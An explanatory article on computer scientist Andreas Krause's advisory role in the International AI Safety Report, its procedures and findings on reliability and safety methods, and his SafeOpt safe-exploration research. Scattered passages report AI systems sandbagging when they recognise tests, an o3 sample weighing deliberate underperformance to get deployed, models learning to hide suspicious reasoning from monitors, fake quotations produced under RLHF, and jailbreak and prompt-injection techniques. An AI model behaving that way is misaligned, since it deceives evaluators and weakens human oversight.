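# Andreas Krause and the International AI Safety Report

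## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what did Krause do as a senior adviser?

Andreas Krause is a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich in Switzerland who specializes in machine learning. He was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how developers can limit that harm. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs the report, and the UK government helps run its secretariat. Krause's name appears in the interim report of May 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025, but not in the two shorter updates of autumn 2025 or the second full edition of February 2026.

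Krause studied in Munich, received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2008 and taught at Caltech before joining ETH, according to *Prof. Andreas Krause*, a profile by the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT. He leads ETH's Learning and Adaptive Systems group and is the founding chairman of the ETH AI Center. His group studies "reliable data-driven decision making under uncertainty", according to *Andreas Krause*, a biography from his time on the jury of the science foundation Falling Walls in 2022. This roughly means studying how a program that learns from data should act when the results of its actions are uncertain.

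Krause also has a commercial interest in the field. He co-founded LatticeFlow, an ETH spin-off that helps organisations check whether their AI systems are robust and trustworthy, and LatticeFlow AI's *About us* page still lists him as a scientific advisor. The company worked with ETH and INSAIT to develop COMPL-AI, a mapping of the European Union's AI Act that helps AI teams meet regulatory standards. The International AI Safety Report should, under its founding principles, be transparent about its contributors' interests. Its contributor lists give only ETH Zurich as Krause's affiliation, so a reader would not learn of LatticeFlow there. Nothing suggests that the company's business affected the text.

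### Origin and scope

In November 2023, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Thirty nations agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) web page describes this background. Bengio had an interim report ready within six months, in time for the next summit in Seoul. The full report ("the 2025 report") came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025.

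Both editions cover only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes a model, the mathematical core such as GPT-4, from a system, the product around it such as the ChatGPT app. A model still counts as general-purpose after someone adapts it to a narrower job. A model that handles many distinct tasks within a single science also counts, so the examples include AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. Narrow AI, built for one task or a few similar ones, is outside the scope, although the report draws on evidence about it where it helps.

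The 2025 report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques exist to address those risks. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. Malfunctions include poor reliability, bias and loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. The report makes no policy recommendations.

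Writing stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published the next month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them at the front. By October 2025 the project had begun to issue Key Updates, short reports between the full editions. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio explains that they were needed because a single yearly publication cannot keep pace with the field.

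### What a senior adviser could and could not decide

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures from 1 February 2024, sets the rules for the work. The Chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording (paragraph 17), and appoints a writing group and a group of senior advisers. The writing group drafts the text, and the senior advisers provide "direction, advice, and support" to the writers (paragraph 19). Paragraph 20 requires both groups to be named in print and gives them shared credit as contributors.

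A third body is the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members the Chair does not choose. Governments nominate one member for each country at Bletchley, and the United Nations and other international bodies also have seats. The Panel meets at least twice while each report is being prepared and comments on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat seek consensus among its members, and the Chair decides if there is none. Under paragraph 33, members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

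Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used that right in the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Its page of differing views records his concern that the tone was excessively negative and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

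Senior advisers had no such outlet. If Krause had objected to a passage, he could have told the writers or Bengio, and Bengio would have decided. Nothing in the procedures would have put his objection or his agreement in print. Shared credit doesn't show an adviser's views on particular passages either, since it attaches the adviser's name to the whole document. The procedures also leave open how much work advisers do. They don't set a minimum number of meetings, divide the chapters among advisers or require them to approve the final text.

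The report cannot be read as a statement of Krause's own views, because both editions that name him carry a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of Bengio, of the governments behind the project or of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups". The contributors to the 2025 report do speak as "we" in places, saying that they continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major, that they nevertheless consider the report essential for improving collective understanding, and that people need constructive discussion of AI to enjoy its benefits safely. These statements are a thin basis for attributing anything to one adviser among 96 contributors. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 report use a softer disclaimer, that the text "does not necessarily represent" individual views.

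Three contributors to the 2025 report from Swiss institutions held three different positions under these rules:

- Florian Tramèr, also of ETH Zurich, was in the writing group and so helped to draft the text.
- Krause advised the people who drafted it.
- Christian Busch was Switzerland's nominee on the Panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* gives his post as deputy head of innovation at the Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research.

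Only Busch could have had a dissent printed, and only Busch was there on Switzerland's behalf. Krause's appointment came from Bengio.

### What the work involved

There is no public record of the advice Krause gave, so the nature of the work can only be inferred from general descriptions, which differ between editions. Bengio's closing note to the interim report places the advisers close to the drafting. Apart from the Panel's feedback, Bengio limited input to the writing group, the senior advisers and some outside experts on particular sections, including a very limited set of civil society organisations. Bengio also wrote that comprehensive coverage of the risks had been a top priority for the writers and advisers. Bengio excluded private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, but that rule evidently did not extend to academics who had co-founded companies.

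The group of reviewers widened for the 2025 report, whose acknowledgements name 19 from civil society and 14 from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government nonetheless states that industry and government had no influence over the content. Both can be true if "influence" means the power to decide, because the Chair and the writers chose which comments to accept. At least formally, they had much the same discretion over an adviser's comments.

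By 2026 the advisers seem to act more as reviewers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people, whose early drafts go first to outside specialists. A consolidated draft then goes to the Panel, the senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society, and the writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate". Krause did not advise this edition, so the description may not fit his role. The February 2024 procedures explicitly cover the two editions he did advise, the interim report and the 2025 report, and their word "direction" is stronger than "review". The procedures alone don't establish how much direction the advisers gave in practice.

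Accounts by other advisers offer limited help in establishing what Krause did. Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, both senior advisers from the interim report onwards, discussed the 2026 report at a public session in February 2026. In Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), which includes a transcript, Tiedrich calls serving as an adviser an honour and credits Nelson with a significant contribution. In the accompanying summary, Nelson presents the report as a "ground truth" that deliberately leaves policy to others. The summary does not mention hours, meetings or drafts, and both advisers were speaking about their own service and about the report's purpose more than how it was made.

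Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton and a member of the 2025 writing group, told Ambreen Ali for *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that the report was valuable for showing what experts with "wildly different opinions" agree on. He thought that even laying out their disagreements was helpful. According to Ali's article, Kapoor led a section on open AI models and argued there for judging their risk against what existing technology already makes possible. No available source links Krause to a specific passage in this way.

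### The membership record

The contributor lists do at least establish when Krause served.

| Edition | Date | Senior advisers | Krause among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 26 | Yes |
| 2025 report | January 2025 | 32 | Yes |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 23 | No |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 23 | No |
| 2026 report | February 2026 | 24 | No |

Between the interim report and the 2025 report, the group lost one member, Paul Christiano, who had moved to the US AI Safety Institute. It gained seven, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Bernhard Schölkopf. The group was much smaller for the First Key Update, with 23 advisers, all of whom had advised on the 2025 report. The same 23 advised on the Second Key Update. The 2026 report adds one newcomer, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University.

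Nine people on the 2025 list are missing from the 2026 list: Krause, Olubayo Adekanmbi, David Dalrymple, Edward Felten, Pascale Fung, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Percy Liang, Alice Oh and Dawn Song. According to notes in the 2025 report, Adekanmbi and Fung had contributed before taking up roles at EqualyzAI and Meta respectively. Krause's entry has no such note, and none of the later lists gives a reason for his absence.

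Schölkopf advised on the 2025 report and returned to the role in 2026, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tramèr, like Krause, is not on the 2026 list.

### Criticism of the process, and what changed

The procedures drew criticism while Krause was an adviser. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper by 24 authors that grew out of an expert workshop held with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative the month before. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of risks from advanced AI, but thought its design too narrow in several respects.

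They complained that the interim report covered only general-purpose AI, a small part of the field, and left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on societies. It also concentrated on risks, they said, when many countries care as much or more about benefits. They objected that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and that the UK had set the procedures unilaterally and given the Chair full editorial control. The UK government describes the procedures as agreed by the Chair and the Panel. They also noted that the process had no way to take in classified or proprietary data, or the views of the public, and that its initial mandate was one year.

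Pouget's colleagues on the paper included Kwan Yee Ng, who was in the interim report's writing group, and Claire Dennis, who is listed in the secretariat of the 2025 report. Pouget and colleagues called such limitations inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project. They proposed that the United Nations run a broad, slower process with its member states, while independent scientists continued a separate annual assessment confined to advanced AI. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, on which Krause also sat, had recommended a UN scientific panel in its own interim report.

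The complaint about the short mandate was the one most fully addressed, as the project became a series, with a second full edition and Key Updates in between. It still lacked the permanent international home that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The UK committed to providing the secretariat until one could be agreed, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, were still doing that work for the 2026 report. Participation widened mostly through outside review. The 2026 report lists 30 reviewers from civil society and 18 from industry, several of them from Africa and Asia, while the Panel still drew on roughly the same 30 countries, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added since the interim report.

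Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the 2025 report's treatment of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The narrower scope fits the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues had proposed, though it can look like a retreat from the criticism. The UN had by then created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Bengio cites complementing it as one advantage of the narrower focus. Editorial control did not change, and the Chair still had ultimate responsibility for the 2026 report.

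## What does the report say about reliability and the methods for making AI safer?

The 2025 report defines reliability as an AI system's ability to perform its intended function consistently, and Bengio lists three ways systems fall short. They hallucinate, or make up facts and sources. One system cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. They also fail at common-sense reasoning, sometimes getting basic arithmetic wrong. Finally, they can lack accurate or current knowledge and so give people incorrect medical information.

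Some of the harm comes from people overestimating these systems. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, which led some lawyers to use it in their work. It did substantially worse when researchers changed the test conditions or compared it with people who had passed on their first attempt. Lawyers who relied on it without adequate checks faced professional consequences for its errors. Similarly, in a 2022 study, programmers who used AI wrote code with more security flaws without realising it, though Bengio notes that models had improved substantially since then.

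The bar exam case also appears in the interim report, where Bengio used it to illustrate "product functionality issues". That chapter used a published taxonomy with four groups, none of which was hallucination: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication, such as overstated capabilities. Bengio focused largely on what sellers tell buyers, and warned that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

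By January 2025, the International AI Safety Report had reorganised its discussion of reliability around the errors AI systems make, starting with hallucination. It kept users' misconceptions as one of the two main causes of reliability problems, alongside the technology's limits. According to the report, both get worse because companies have an incentive to release products before anyone has evaluated them adequately.

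Developers can try to reduce hallucination by training a model further to be truthful, letting it look things up in a database or having software flag doubtful answers. Bengio found no robust evidence of how well these methods work.

### Why testing before release misses failures

General-purpose AI accepts almost any input, and people use it in ways its developers did not plan for, so testers cannot try every case. For instance, people speak thousands of languages, and some researchers found that chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in the training data. A model may also pass its tests at release but mislead people later because it relies on outdated information.

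Bengio describes four layers of risk assessment. Model testing usually uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Field tests study the system under real conditions, and long-term impact assessments track its effects on people and society.

Existing work relies heavily on model testing, which has known defects. Small changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and its training data may include the test questions. Red-teamers adapt to the system they are testing, so they find more problems, but finding nothing does not show that a risk is unlikely. The results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make.

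Evaluators also face practical constraints. Companies have sometimes given them only several days with a new model, and often let them see only its inputs and outputs. Users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release. Bengio also criticises a "build-then-test" culture, in which AI developers mostly begin their assessment once the model exists. In conventional risk management, engineers analyse the causes of possible accidents before they finish the design.

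Developers need the same tests to measure reliability and to judge methods for improving it. Bengio points out that if existing techniques cannot measure reliability robustly, nobody can dependably assess those methods either. The evidence for every training method and safeguard in the report is therefore open to doubt.

More tests had become available since the interim report. The 2025 report's examples include an AI Safety Benchmark from a consortium of academic and industry researchers, and COMPL-AI, the AI Act framework that Krause's spin-off LatticeFlow helped develop. The passage does not mention LatticeFlow, and there is no record of who proposed including COMPL-AI. Bengio does not claim that COMPL-AI works better than other tools.

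### Training on human feedback

A general-purpose model first learns from trillions of pieces of data to imitate what people write. Developers then ask people to rate its answers and train it to produce answers that would earn high ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bengio says the growing use of human feedback has substantially reduced some kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as offensive outputs.

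A rater's approval is an imperfect measure of what is good for the user. The interim report had already noted that several widely used chatbots tend to agree with a user's opinions whether or not they are true. The 2025 report added more worrying evidence from a study in which people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system trained on their ratings. Its summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often included fake quotations that the raters took for real. Training had rewarded errors that were hard to spot, so more training of the same kind would not have helped.

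Human ratings are also very few compared with the data the model first learned from, so they may not fully remove harmful knowledge it picked up from that data. Developers can use AI to produce more feedback, or ask people for richer feedback, which takes more time and effort.

Another approach, scalable oversight, is meant for tasks that the human evaluator cannot do or check alone. The AI system might debate itself over the right answer while a person judges the argument. In May 2024 Bengio called published research in this area highly preliminary. By January 2025 experiments had shown that debate can help people find the right answers to hard questions, and there were early signs that it could also improve training. But the clearly positive results came from a simple reading comprehension task, and results on mathematics problems were mixed. Nobody had yet used the method to train a general-purpose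 system.

The interim report described a proposal from some researchers for AI systems that remain uncertain about their own goals, and so seek information or defer to people when instructions are ambiguous. Developers had not built this into the most capable models. The 2025 chapter on training omits the proposal.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes further work on the ratings. Researchers looked for misleading patterns in human feedback and gave evaluators tools for catching a model's errors. Both measures address the problem of the fake quotations fairly directly. But it remained difficult to specify good behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it reliably across real uses.

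### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers create inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them properly. People or software can write these inputs. The developers of major general-purpose systems use the technique, and the interim report called it a main way to make models more robust.

The main limit of adversarial training is that developers generally need an example of a failure before they can train against it, and there are far too many possible inputs to search. Bengio also warned in the interim report that image models made to resist attacks often do worse on ordinary images, and that the technique can make language models less robust to attacks that were not part of their training. The 2025 chapter on training does not repeat this warning.

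Both editions found that attackers could get past a model's defences with low to moderate effort. By the later edition, both attackers and defenders had learned to use knowledge of a model's inner workings. Bengio judged that attackers still had the advantage. That could change for models whose developers keep the parameters private, because outsiders cannot study how those models work inside.

The most encouraging result in the 2025 report comes from a study in which a system that had seen one example of an attack went on to resist more than 95% of attacks of the same kind. This doesn't help the first victim, but it makes quick detection valuable. Bengio therefore suggests that safety frameworks should focus for now on finding new failures and responding before they cause unacceptable harm.

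The Second Key Update has figures for later progress against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. AI developers' own reports show that the success rate of these attacks fell slightly across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Ten tries is a sensible measure because a real attacker can try more than once. The data behind these rates come from a crowd-sourced study that recorded more than 60,000 successful attacks.

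### Interpretability

Developers train a general-purpose model rather than designing its abilities piece by piece. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output matches the training data. Bengio writes that scientists' understanding of the resulting models is more like their understanding of growing brains or cells than of aeroplanes. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside these models.

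One method is to look for features, which are mathematical patterns in the network that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a particular place or an error in computer code. Reviewers can use features to find undesirable material in a model's training data or outputs on a larger scale than they could by reading. Researchers can also try to edit a model's internal parts directly, which sometimes takes less data or computing power than retraining it.

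The detailed study of models' inner workings progressed noticeably between the two editions that Krause advised on. In May 2024, Bengio could cite thorough explanations only of very small networks doing very simple tasks, and the approach did not yet compete with other ways of analysing models for practical purposes. The 2025 report describes features for people, places and abstract concepts, as well as a preliminary study in which an AI agent did some of the interpreting. Bengio saw no clear barrier to doing this on a larger scale.

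Even so, the 2025 report cautions that the methods depend on major simplifying assumptions, and that some have failed basic checks or proved unhelpful in practice. Edits generally work only for very specific behaviours and tend to have side effects. A large model spreads information across many neurons, so finding a pattern for one concept doesn't show that researchers have found everything relevant to it. The interim report had said that such methods cannot rule out harmful or unexpected actions. Asking a language model to explain its own decisions doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations can be misleading.

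A year later, in the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers still often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, which makes it harder to design safety tests or decide who is liable for harm.

### Monitoring during use

Monitoring adds safeguards to the system around the model without changing the model itself. Software can check users' requests, the model's internal activity and its outputs. When it detects something unusual or risky, the system can block the material, edit it or pass it on for investigation. Bengio considers many of these techniques simple and effective in typical use, with few technical barriers to wide adoption. But scientists lacked a thorough quantitative understanding of how well they work in real settings, and moderately skilled users could often get round them.

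In one study, warning labels raised people's detection of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, from 10.7% to 21.6%, which still left most of them undetected. Watermarks, hidden patterns that mark content as AI-generated, allow almost perfect detection if nobody has tampered with them. Bengio compares them to fingerprints, which criminals can avoid leaving but which are still very useful to the police.

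A person can also check a system's decisions, but this is expensive, and impossible for a chat service that answers millions of users at once. People who oversee automated systems tend to trust them too much, so a human check may protect less than it appears to.

Most of these methods were already in the interim report. The 2025 report added coverage of logs of what a system does and early research on monitoring through computer hardware. It also covers AI agents more, which carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. One precaution for an agent that can run its own code is to confine it to a separate computing environment, away from the user's files. This is hard to do when the job requires the agent to act directly in the world.

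By November 2025, developers could also monitor the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer, checking it for signs of trouble. Bengio and colleagues note that if developers also use this reasoning as feedback in training, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious steps while still producing the undesired result. Developers who want to keep monitoring the reasoning therefore have a reason not to train on it. Some developers have also begun to require users to approve an agent's plan before the agent acts.

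Every method has gaps, so all the editions recommend or describe several layers of protection, where one can catch what another misses. The Second Key Update also cites research in which sophisticated attacks defeated several layers, so adding safeguards helps less than it would if each failed independently.

### Reliability and testing in the 2026 report

Systems generally became more reliable during 2025, and companies deployed them much more widely. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations and many other failures became less likely, although systems still often made mistakes on more complex tasks. In one medical study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the questions.

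The list of failures also grew from three kinds to five. Hallucination and basic reasoning failures remain, and outdated or inaccurate information now counts as hallucination. A new category covers failures on unfamiliar inputs, such as misclassifying an image because the lighting has changed. The other two new categories concern agents. One agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool, and groups of agents have failed to manage a shared resource because their individual incentives conflicted. An agent's mistake can do harm before anyone can review it, so a lower error rate does not necessarily mean less harm.

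Testing had become harder. The 2025 report had noted that an advanced system might behave well only under observation, but had found little evidence of how likely this was. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests. In one sample, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the possibility that its task was a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and the question of whether to do badly on purpose in order to be deployed. One such sample does not show how often suspicion changes a model's behaviour, but experiments have found models performing worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. Models had also become better at exploiting loopholes in tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected until after release.

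Benchmarks also had older problems. Many use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer through shortcuts. In another study, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks did not measure these errors, so they would have missed them even if the models could not recognise a test.

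In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. More capable models also became available for anyone to download and study, which helped outside researchers somewhat.

Bengio and colleagues still found no combination of methods that could ensure the high reliability needed in critical domains. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists could not yet offer a comparable assurance that a general-purpose AI system would avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

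## How do the safety guarantees in Krause's research compare with what the report finds possible?

Krause's research group works on numerical assurances of safety, but for much simpler systems than the ones the report covers. A typical problem is a machine that must learn by trial and error when some trials would do damage. Safe exploration means learning this way while avoiding, with high probability, any trial that would break a safety limit. Krause is not known to have publicly compared this research with the report's findings, so the comparison here is independent and is not evidence of what he advised.

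### How SafeOpt works

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which Krause wrote with Sui, Gotovos and one other colleague, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of the paper's examples is a doctor choosing among patterns of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury. Some patterns help and some hurt, and nobody knows in advance which. But similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so the doctor can start with a safe one and gradually try patterns that differ more from it.

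In SafeOpt, each possible setting x has an unknown score, and a setting is safe if its score is at least h, the safety threshold. After trying a setting, the algorithm receives a noisy measurement of its score. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these measurements to estimate the score of every setting, with a margin of uncertainty that is smaller near settings already tried. The lower confidence bound, l(x), is the estimate minus the margin. If the estimate is 0.8 and the margin is 0.2, l(x) is 0.6.

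SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ as safe if some setting x that it has already certified satisfies

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change with distance. The formula subtracts the largest possible drop in score between x and x′ from the lowest plausible score at x, and the result must still be above the threshold.

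Suppose l(x) = 0.6, L = 2 and h = 0. The score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below zero within 0.3 of x, and SafeOpt certifies every setting in that range as safe.

If the true L is 4, the same calculation can label unsafe settings as safe. At a distance of 0.3, the score could be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, well below the threshold. Only settings within 0.15 of x are sure to be safe, but the algorithm may try any setting within 0.3, and the formula includes no check that would reveal the error.

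SafeOpt never tries a setting outside the certified set. Within that set, it considers settings that might be the best and settings that might let it certify new ones, and it tries the one with the most uncertain score. The set can grow with evidence, but some safe settings may lie beyond a stretch of unsafe ones that the algorithm cannot cross. SafeOpt therefore looks for the best setting it can reach safely, which may be worse than the best overall.

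Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in a run is safe and the algorithm gets close to the best reachable setting within a limited number of trials. The user chooses δ. If δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every trial is safe.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof holds only under certain assumptions:

- The user can supply at least one safe setting to start from.
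- The score changes smoothly, no faster than L allows, and the function behind it is not too complex.
- Each trial yields a measurement of the score.
- Errors in the measurements average out to zero and stay within a known bound.

The user has to supply L. In their simulations, Sui and colleagues estimated it from random functions drawn from the statistical model, so the estimate is only as good as the model's match with reality. They also describe a variant that can certify a setting from its own lower confidence bound, which makes the method less sensitive to L. In practice a user can drop L, but then safety depends entirely on the statistical model.

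Krause and his colleagues compared SafeOpt with a standard algorithm with no safety limit. In one test the algorithms recommended films, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user's rating was below the average of all ratings. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe, while the standard algorithm's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was not. Over longer runs SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, though very rarely.

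The spinal cord test used data from 351 stimulations of injured rats. SafeOpt explored a large part of the settings it could safely reach, while the standard algorithm soon broke the limit. Both tests used existing data, so they are decent evidence that the method suits realistic problems but don't show how it would perform with live patients.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to four-rotor drones. The algorithm tuned the parameters of the drone's controller, again starting with a safe set of parameters and expanding it.

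SafeOpt simplifies the problem considerably by treating each trial as separate. A robot's move changes which moves are safe next, and a bad one may leave it unable to go back. Sui and colleagues acknowledged that this problem is more general and that they got stronger guarantees partly by avoiding it. Krause has since worked on it with co-authors in papers such as *Safe model-based reinforcement learning with stability guarantees* and *Safe reinforcement learning via confidence-based filters*. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Another of his papers, *Safe and near-optimal control with online dynamics learning*, concerns controllers that learn how a system behaves while operating it.

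Two 2026 papers, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, each cite several of Krause's papers. The second also cites a proposal to seek guarantees for AI much more broadly.

### What the report says about guarantees

None of the report's three full or interim editions found comparable guarantees for general-purpose AI. In the interim report, Bengio concluded that existing methods were "insufficient to prove that systems are safe". He said there, and again in the 2025 report, that computer scientists could not give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y".

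The interim report also explains why narrow systems are easier to assess. Engineers can measure fairly confidently how often a spam filter will block a legitimate message. The risk of toxic language from a chatbot is much harder to measure, because people disagree about what is toxic and it depends on the context. Bengio mentions nuclear power, where some operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. It was not clear how anyone could derive such a figure for general-purpose AI.

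Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets stated conditions, is one possible route to a safety guarantee. In theory, a proof of robustness could cover every possible attack. The interim report said this was impossible with current models and methods.

The 2025 report slightly softened the interim report's claim that practically useful, provable guarantees "are not possible" with general-purpose AI, saying instead that they "have yet to be demonstrated". But Bengio still found no practical technique for obtaining "even approximate guarantees", although researchers were working on probabilistic ones. Even a guarantee that, like SafeOpt's, allowed a small, known chance of failure would therefore have been a major advance. Bengio thought that guaranteed safety might require significant changes to the architecture of general-purpose systems, and that regulation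 of current ones would have to focus on minimising harm.

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe the obstacles more specifically. Existing proofs assume that test conditions match real use. Researchers have not tested these proofs against many types of attacker and cannot yet scale them to large models. AI developers had made little use of formal verification in their products, and experts disagreed significantly about its promise.

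### Would SafeOpt's assumptions hold for a language model?

Suppose a developer wanted to adjust a language model in the way SafeOpt adjusts a drone, starting from safe behaviour and expanding gradually.

The assumption of a safe starting point is the easiest to satisfy, because a model that refuses every request is safe in most respects, though useless. A model already on the market would be a more useful starting point, but good test results don't establish that it is safe.

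Smoothness is a much bigger problem. The 2025 report cites research in which further training on only ten examples of harmful text could undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The 2026 report describes how putting a harmful request in the past tense can get round a model's safety training. In both cases a small change makes a large difference to safety. A large enough L would allow for such jumps, but the certified range might then shrink to almost nothing. With l(x) = 0.6 and h = 0, an L of 600 certifies only the settings within 0.001 of x. The developer could look for a measure of distance that puts requests with similar risks close together, but finding it would probably take much of the knowledge about the model that the guarantee was meant to provide.

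SafeOpt also needs a safety score after every trial. An instrument can record how strongly a muscle responds, but many of a chatbot's answers are hard to score. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Even an experienced doctor would need time to evaluate the answer. In other cases the harm depends on who is asking. An account of the weaknesses in a country's defences against biological attack could help either a student or an attacker. Developers can measure something narrower, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests from a fixed list, but the guarantee would apply only to that list.

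SafeOpt can cope with inaccurate measurements because it assumes their errors average out over repeated trials. That assumption fails when the errors all lean in one direction. This happened when raters took an AI system's fake quotations for real ones, and it would happen if a model recognised a test and behaved well because of it. Repeating such measurements would only narrow the margin of uncertainty around the wrong number.

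SafeOpt selects every setting itself, so it can stay within the certified set. A chatbot's developer doesn't control what users type, and some users try to make the chatbot fail, so the developer would have to certify each version of the model against everything users might type.

These problems don't rule out guarantees for part of a larger system. If a language model were directing a robot, for example, engineers might be able to guarantee limits on the robot's speed or force. But those limits wouldn't prevent the same model from giving bad medical advice.

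### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some of the report's contributors think much broader guarantees are worth pursuing. Bengio helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), as did David Dalrymple and Stuart Russell, who were senior advisers alongside Krause. The paper proposes equipping an AI system with three components: a world model that predicts how the system will affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can produce a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, so this kind of guarantee, like SafeOpt's, can be probabilistic.

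The 2025 report describes a version in which the verifier checks each action before the AI system takes it. This largely avoids the smoothness problem, because the verifier does not have to predict how the neural network will respond to a slightly different request. Bengio also argues that mathematical guarantees may hold in situations outside the system's training and testing, where spot checks reveal little. People could also inspect the world model's assumptions, which is hard to do with a neural network.

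*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, and describes another approach in which developers turn part of what an AI system has learned into formally verified code. The system would lose some of its abilities, because not everything it has learned could be written as code, just as a physicist can usually write a program for a rocket-steering method she has discovered but not for how she recognises her mother. The document also states that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

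Critics focus on the world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that it will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

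SafeOpt illustrates the objection on a small scale. If the user sets L to 2 when the true value is 4, the proof is still valid but the description of the machine is wrong, and checking the proof again would not reveal the error.

A later post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the proposal and names Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms as the most substantive. The proposal contains a partial answer. A world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the intended use, and where possible it should err on the side of overestimating the system's effects. That seems a good answer for a drone, since a model of its flight can leave out almost everything else. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because the effects of its advice depend on what millions of people do with it.

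## What has Krause said in public about AI risk and about the report?

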